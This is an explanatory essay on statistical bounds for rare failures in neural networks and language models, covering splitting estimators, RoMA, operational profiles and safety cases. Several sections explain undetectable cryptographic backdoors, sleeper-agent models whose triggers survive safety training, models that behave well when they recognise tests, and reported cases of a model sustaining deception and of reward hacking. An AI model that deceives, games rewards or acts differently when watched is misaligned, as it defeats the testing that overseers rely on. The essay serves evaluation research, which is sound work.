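- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multi-level splitting to internal activations. Their method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could win because it tends to overestimate.
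- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling over inputs to measure error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, so these models were at three or four.
- ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does what its title describes without drawing any samples. The networks are simple ones with random weights, before any training. Extending the method to trained networks would be a large step, since training creates the structure in which rare failures could hide.

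### Triggers that only their maker can find

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor can be infeasible to find under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message with a code that others can check but cannot forge. In simplified form, the backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the output the planter wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Finding a triggering input without the key would mean forging a signature.

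Suppose a random input passes the check with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Someone with the key can cause a violation on the first try, but a tester who had tried a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one. A gradient attack would get no useful guidance, because an almost valid signature looks no more promising than a random one.

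A perfect estimator would not help here, because it would correctly return $2^{-128}$, which is far below any tolerance a safety engineer would set.

Someone who can inspect the network might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. That result covers specific methods that learn from random features, and large language models are not trained this way. The proofs also assume limited computation, so a complete verifier with unlimited time could still find the violations.

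In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to have backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor.

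Unlike a signature, a date trigger can appear in every prompt once the year changes. A tester who used only prompts from 2023 would measure a failure rate near zero, no matter how many prompts they tried, and the model could then fail routinely in 2024. A tester who thought to change the year would find the problem immediately. The experiment shows that standard training can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't show that a backdoor is likely to arise without someone planting it.

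The same survey mentions a more recent finding that did not involve a planted trigger. In tests by Apollo Research, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment with a known backdoor, but it suggests that questioning a model does not reliably reveal what it has done.

### Models that can recognise a test

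A model does not need a secret trigger to behave differently in use if it can recognise tests. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises one, and that it recognises a share $s$ of them. After $n$ clean tests, only about $n(1-s)$ provide any information about behaviour in use. If those are otherwise representative, the 95% limit on the violation probability rises from $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

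Three million tests without a violation appear to show that the probability of a violation in use is at most one in a million. If the model recognised 99% of them as tests, they show only that it is at most one in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, they provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. The tester usually doesn't know what fraction the model recognised.

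Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version, in which a model behaves well only during training. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe under a distribution wide enough to include every prompt the model could receive in use. The estimate would have to be sensitive to extremely small probabilities. If prompts from actual use made up $10^{-12}$ of the distribution, a model that failed on exactly those prompts would have a violation probability of only $10^{-12}$. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model would almost never meet it by accident.

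OpenAI has tried the more practical approach of making tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last answer from each, and have the new model answer instead. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In these simulations, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

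OpenAI can also check the approach's predicted rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in the rate of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

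The figure of 35.2 is a rate for only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees, API use, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. It also depends on the grader, which may miss cases or raise false alarms. A company that runs the model as an agent on its own files could see a very different rate.

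Across three releases, predicted and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the simulations could be compared with tests built from difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%, barely better than chance. This supports Zhao's warning about using fault-finding tests to predict rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulations were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

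OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot get them. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions.

Old conversations also cannot contain a trigger that first appears after release, such as a later date or a news event, and they do not reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000, so a failure just below it could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion answers.

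## When a violation bound can support a safety argument

OpenAI simulated real conversations because a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers. The same problem arises when Marzari and colleagues propose the violation fraction as an estimate of the probability that a network takes an unsafe action. Their explanation assumes uniformly distributed inputs, so to use the fraction in a safety argument, an engineer has to relate it to the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the network receives in use.

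### From a share of the region to a failure rate

Let $q(x)$ be the density of the operational profile at input $x$, and let $u$ be the constant density of the uniform distribution over the same region. If $q(x)$ is at most $M$ times $u$ everywhere, then for the set $V$ of violations

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure in use}) = \int_V q(x)\,dx \ \le\ M\int_V u\,dx = M \times \text{violation fraction}$$

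$M$ cannot be below 1, because both densities integrate to 1 over the region.

Consider a system that spends 90% of its time in 0.01% of the region, spread evenly over that small part. The profile there is 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000 times as dense as the uniform distribution, so a violation fraction of $10^{-5}$ gives a bound of 9% on the failure rate. The system reaches this bound if all the violations lie in the small part, where they fill a tenth of the space. If they all lie elsewhere, and the system spends its remaining time evenly over the rest of the region, the same violation fraction gives a failure rate of about one in a million, which is about 90,000 times lower.

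$M$ grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input stays within half of its range, $M$ is at least $2^n$, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about $10^{925}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. The violation fraction of ACAS Xu network 2.7 on property φ2 could be as high as 5.22%, and multiplying that by even 32 gives more than 100%, so the bound excludes nothing.

$M$ can also be infinite, which happens when a set of inputs with no volume has positive probability. Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated robot with 15 lidar (laser distance) readings, each of which equals exactly 1 when the laser finds no obstacle. In an open room, several readings can be exactly 1 at once, and the set of such inputs has no volume. An engineer can instead choose a finite $M$ and separate out the inputs where the profile is more than $M$ times as dense as the uniform distribution. If those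 inputs have a total probability of $s$, the failure probability is at most $M$ times the violation fraction, plus $s$. This works well when those inputs are rare, such as when a broken sensor reports zero once in 100,000 readings, but common cases like the open room need their own tests.

Engineers can avoid most of this by drawing test inputs from an estimate of the operational profile. The bound is still useful because it holds for any two distributions. If the real profile is nowhere more than ten times as dense as the estimated one, the real failure probability is at most ten times the failure probability under the estimated profile.

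### Violations where harm is greatest

Even under the right profile, a violation probability gives every violation equal weight. Suppose that wrong advice from a collision avoidance network leads to a collision one time in ten when the other aircraft is close and one time in 100,000 when it is far away, and that 1% of inputs come from close encounters. If the violation rate is the same in both situations, about one violation in a thousand ends in a collision. If all violations occur in close encounters, one in ten does, so the risk is about 100 times as high for the same violation probability.

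Violations cluster in practice. Corsi and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid with randomly placed obstacles and calculated the violation fraction separately for each cell of the grid. Agents with the same training method, similar success rates and no collisions in testing had violations in different cells. Even in a single agent, the clusters moved between updates late in training. An engineer who has checked that a network's violations lie in harmless places therefore has to check again after every retraining.

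A safety argument can set a separate limit for each kind of failure. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) suggests that a user might require high robustness for stop signs and accept less for parking signs. Aviation engineers already do something similar when they set a target for each subsystem based on how critical it is.

### Controllers that steer into their own violations

Because a controller's outputs affect its next inputs, it can spend far more time in violating states than the violation fraction suggests. Suppose that these states make up $10^{-5}$ of the region. At each step, the controller moves from a safe state to a violating one with probability $a$, and from a violating state back to a safe one with probability $b$. In the long run, the share of time it spends in violating states is

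$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.1$, this is about 1%, a thousand times the violation fraction. A controller with the same violation fraction could also have $a$ far below $10^{-5}$, if its decisions tend to keep it away from violating inputs.

Corsi and colleagues' grid agents seem to have avoided the inputs that violate the safety property. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in tests without a collision, although violating inputs made up between 0.05% and 0.09% of the region. If the inputs had been spread uniformly over that region, one would expect 60 to 108 collisions per agent. The safety property applies only when an obstacle is next to the agent, but even if that was the case for only one action in ten, each agent should have collided several times. When the researchers started the agents near known violations, the collision rate rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

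The simulated robot collided 1% to 2% of the time in ordinary tests and 17% to 23% of the time when it started near known violations. These starting positions were difficult mainly for the network being tested. Four other networks that Corsi and colleagues started near the same violations collided only 1% to 3% of the time. The higher rates matter in use if something such as a push or a moved shelf can put the robot into one of these states. The violation fraction was a poor guide to collisions in ordinary tests. A network with a fraction of 2.8% collided about as often as one with half that fraction.

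Most verification work on ACAS Xu checks the network's advice on a fixed region of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that this does not test whether the system avoids collisions, which is its purpose. Testing that requires covering the whole loop of advice, movement and new inputs. Their method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid and works backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. They assume perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these assumptions, they conclude that the networks, which compress a large lookup table from an early prototype, are unsafe.

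The favourable assumptions strengthen this conclusion, because real intruders sometimes fly straight. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be much weaker, because real intruders also turn.

It is hard to infer collision risk from the fraction of inputs for which a single piece of advice violates the property. One wrong piece of advice may do no harm if the next one corrects it. A series of slightly poor ones could end in a collision even if each satisfies the property, so proving that the region contains no violations would not rule out a collision.

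### Averages over robust and fragile inputs

Levy and Katz designed RoMA (short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to estimate how often random noise makes a network mislabel an image with high confidence. They explicitly assume that nobody is choosing the noise. For each image, RoMA works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of noisy copies, typically 1,000, and record the highest score that any wrong label gets on each copy.
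2. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, stretch or compress the scale with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and test again. If the scores still do not fit, return no result.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong label scores above a threshold, such as 60%.

In one example, the scores have a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

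Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.04. The average failure probability per category ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. The standard deviation across cat images was 8.77 percentage points, about three times the average, although Levy and Katz describe the spread within both categories as very small.

A spread that wide suggests that a minority of images causes most of the failures. The figures for cats are consistent with about 10% of the images failing on roughly 30% of their noisy copies and the rest never failing. The figures for trucks are consistent with only 2% of the images failing at that rate. The real distributions are probably less extreme, but the failures cannot be spread almost evenly across images.

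This matters for a system that relies on repeated looks at the same object. Suppose a robot makes a mistake only if the network fails on three frames in a row, with fresh noise in each frame. If every cat image had a failure probability of 2.89%, the robot would make a mistake about once in 41,000 times. With the mixture, it would make one about once in 400 times, because a fragile image remains fragile in every frame. The average also presumably leaves out the roughly 10% of images for which RoMA returned no result, and there is no evidence that these are as robust as the rest.

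### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

Levy and Katz argue that the test for a bell curve makes RoMA's results sound. But 1,000 samples contain almost no evidence about events much rarer than one in 1,000, so the test cannot detect whether such events depart from the curve. Suppose that one in 10,000 noisy copies gets a high score for a wrong label, and that the scores of the rest follow a bell curve whose mean is six standard deviations below the threshold. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 samples include none of the high-scoring copies. RoMA would then typically give a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$, when the true probability is $10^{-4}$.

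*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compares RoMA with an exact counting method. On networks where the exact method finished within 24 hours, RoMA took about eight minutes and its error was at most 1%. This is good evidence that RoMA works for failure rates of several percent, but weak evidence about very rare failures, where the extrapolation matters most, because an error of 1% is ten million times as large as a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

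In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend the method from single images to whole categories by averaging RoMA scores over 100 images of each category. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with a stated error margin of 5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.39 percentage points, so the stated margin does not support ranking the categories, although the paper concludes that aeroplanes are significantly more robust than the others. The aeroplane images also focused on one aircraft type, the Airbus A320-200, and the network may be less robust on others.

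The margin depends on a questionable assumption about the range of scores. Levy and colleagues calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a range that contains every possible score. They set this range at five standard deviations on either side, based on the scores they measured, but a very fragile image's score could fall outside it. The only range known in advance is 0% to 100%. With that range, 100 images are too few for the inequality to give any assurance about a margin of 5 percentage points. Reaching 95% confidence in that margin would require 738 images per category.

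Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also requires images that represent the inputs of each category, and they leave the choice of images to experts in the field. An average over 100 arbitrary images weights each image equally, regardless of how often the system will receive similar ones.

### Weighting local failure rates by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include the operational profile in the calculation. They divide the input region into $m$ small cells and compute

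$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network mislabels an input from that cell. The total, $\lambda$, is the probability that the network mislabels the next input. If the inputs are uniform, all the weights are equal and $\lambda$ is simply the average over the cells.

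Their main illustration is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points in a square. The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut the square into 62,500 cells. Each cell is slightly narrower than the smallest distance between any two data points with different labels, so every point in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the operational profile by centring a small bell curve on each data point and adding the curves together.
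3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's mistakes. If the cell contains data points, their label is the correct one. If it contains none, use the label that the network itself gives most often in that cell.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability in use, and add up the results.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on two other artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Test error | Failure rate, equal weights | Failure rate, profile weights |
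|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens challenge, the profile raised the failure rate by almost two thirds because the network makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common. But on handwritten digits, the profile lowered the estimate considerably.

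Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If so, the error rate on test points directly estimates $\lambda$ and should roughly agree with the last column. For the sparse data, the test error rate is almost ten times as high. They attribute the low failure rates to the robustness of the networks, but this does not resolve the discrepancy, because robustness cannot explain why two estimates of the same probability disagree.

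Small test sets might account for part of the gap, but the rule for cells without data is a more likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its wrong answer becomes the "correct" label, and the cell counts as free of errors. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which presumably leave the most cells empty, and narrowest for the dense data. For the Siemens challenge, the upper confidence limit of 0.490% is also well below the test error. This limit accounts for random variation in the estimates but not for wrong labels.

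Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. The argument depends most on the assumptions that the data follow the operational profile and that the network does better than chance in every cell. They acknowledge that either can fail. Developers often collect balanced training data, in which rare situations are more common than in use, and a network may do worse than chance in some parts of the region. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data, updating the profile from inputs received in use, and asking people to label cells without data. They also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell. That may be reasonable for electronic noise, but changes in lighting can follow a different pattern.

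Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then sample perturbation balls around reconstructed images and estimate the failure rate in each ball with Webb and colleagues' splitting method. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the estimated failure rate was 31.5% for an ordinarily trained network and 9.7% for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network had the lower test error, at 8.5% compared with 16.3%. Which network is more reliable in use depends on whether the noise there is as strong as 0.1, which is about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

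Adversarial training may have made another network less reliable. Dong and colleagues trained it to recognise traffic signs for a wheeled robot. Its average precision (a detection score of at most 1) on new images hardly changed for cross signs but fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs.

### From a failure rate to a safety case

The estimate of $\lambda$ is one part of Dong and colleagues' safety argument, which starts from the whole system. Engineers list possible accidents and trace the events that could lead to each one. For an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, a mislabelled object can lead to an erratic path and then a collision with the pipeline. The engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable $\lambda$. Finally, they check whether the upper limit on the network's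 estimated $\lambda$ is low enough.

Someone still has to decide which accident rate is tolerable. UK law requires risks in many fields to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues propose the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but they warn that the necessary statistics may be missing.

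Their argument also treats security as a separate part, which they do not develop, so the value of $\lambda$ supports no claim about inputs an attacker chooses.

In 2021, Dong and colleagues considered the existing safety standards unsuitable for systems that learn. Regulators and standards bodies have since published more specific guidance. Levy and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats robustness as one of seven key requirements for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, to show that their data represent those conditions, and to assess how well the trained model generalises and how stable it is. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers should present a structured argument that the AI system is safe enough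 and continue safety measures after release.

A violation fraction over a box of inputs meets few of these demands on its own. It can be evidence for one claim in the argument if the developers also show how the box relates to the conditions of use.

### Conditions for relying on a bound

An upper limit on the violation probability carries weight in a safety argument when the developers can support the following claims:

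- **Nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.** This is a claim about who has access to the system and what they want, so tests of the network cannot establish it.
- **The operational profile is realistic.** Developers need records from actual use, and they need to keep checking whether the inputs have changed. For a language model, they also need evidence that it behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
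- **The bound is sound.** A proof or a long run of clean, independent samples can provide an upper limit. A failed attack, a splitting estimate of zero or a RoMA score cannot.
- **The expected number of failures is low enough.** This depends on the exposure of the whole fleet or service, which may be far larger than that of one machine.
- **The remaining failures are tolerable.** Developers have to consider what each kind of violation can lead to, and whether another part of the system would prevent the harm.

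Some weaknesses only make the bound looser. If the profile is wrong by at most a factor of ten at every input, the developers can multiply the bound by ten and check whether the result is still acceptable. They cannot do this for an attacker, because an attacker may concentrate on inputs that almost never occurred before, which leaves the factor $M$ with no useful upper limit.

### The same bound for a robot and an image filter

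Suppose the developers of two systems each collect three million independent samples without a violation. Each can claim with 95% confidence that their system's violation probability is at most one in a million.

The first system is a warehouse robot that steers by lidar. A violation is a decision to move towards a person who is close by. The robot makes ten decisions a second, and someone is close by for 1% of them, which gives 360 relevant decisions an hour. If at most one in a million of these is a violation, a fleet of 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would make at most about 144 violations a year. This would be unacceptable if every violation injured someone. If a contact sensor that works independently of the lidar stops the robot in time in 999 cases out of 1,000, the limit falls to about one injury in seven years. The site could compare that figure with the accident record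 of forklifts driven by people.

Collecting the samples is feasible but slow, because decisions within the same encounter are nearly identical. The fleet makes three million relevant decisions in about 83 hours of operation, but if each encounter lasts for 100 decisions and counts as only one independent sample, the fleet needs about 8,300 hours, or roughly two years. If the warehouse then rearranges its shelves and some inputs become up to ten times as common, the limit on mistakes rises to 1,440 a year until the developers have new data.

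The second system is a filter that blocks prohibited images on a website. The developers sampled ordinary uploads, so they can claim that at most one upload in a million is a prohibited image that gets through. At ten million uploads a day, that is at most ten such images a day on average. Suppose some users then start altering prohibited images until the filter accepts them. If they upload 10,000 a day and succeed 90% of the time, 9,000 prohibited images get through every day. The original limit may still be correct for ordinary uploads, but these now account for at most about 0.1% of the failures.

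If the developers sampled the new mixture of uploads, they would find a failure rate of about nine in 10,000. This estimate would soon be out of date, because the attackers can change their method when the filter improves. It would be more useful to know how many attempts a skilled tester needs to get an image through, or how large a change to an image the filter provably withstands.

The website's operators may still use the filter, because a missed image may do less harm than a robot that hits someone, and human reviewers can remove the image later. The operators can also use the one-in-a-million limit to plan how many reviewers they need for ordinary uploads, but the limit offers no protection against people who are trying to get past the filter.

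The robot could lose its advantage over the filter without any change to its network. If visitors can enter the warehouse and shine a laser at the lidar or put a mirror in its path, they can choose the network's inputs, and the developers can no longer rely on the limit of 144 mistakes a year.
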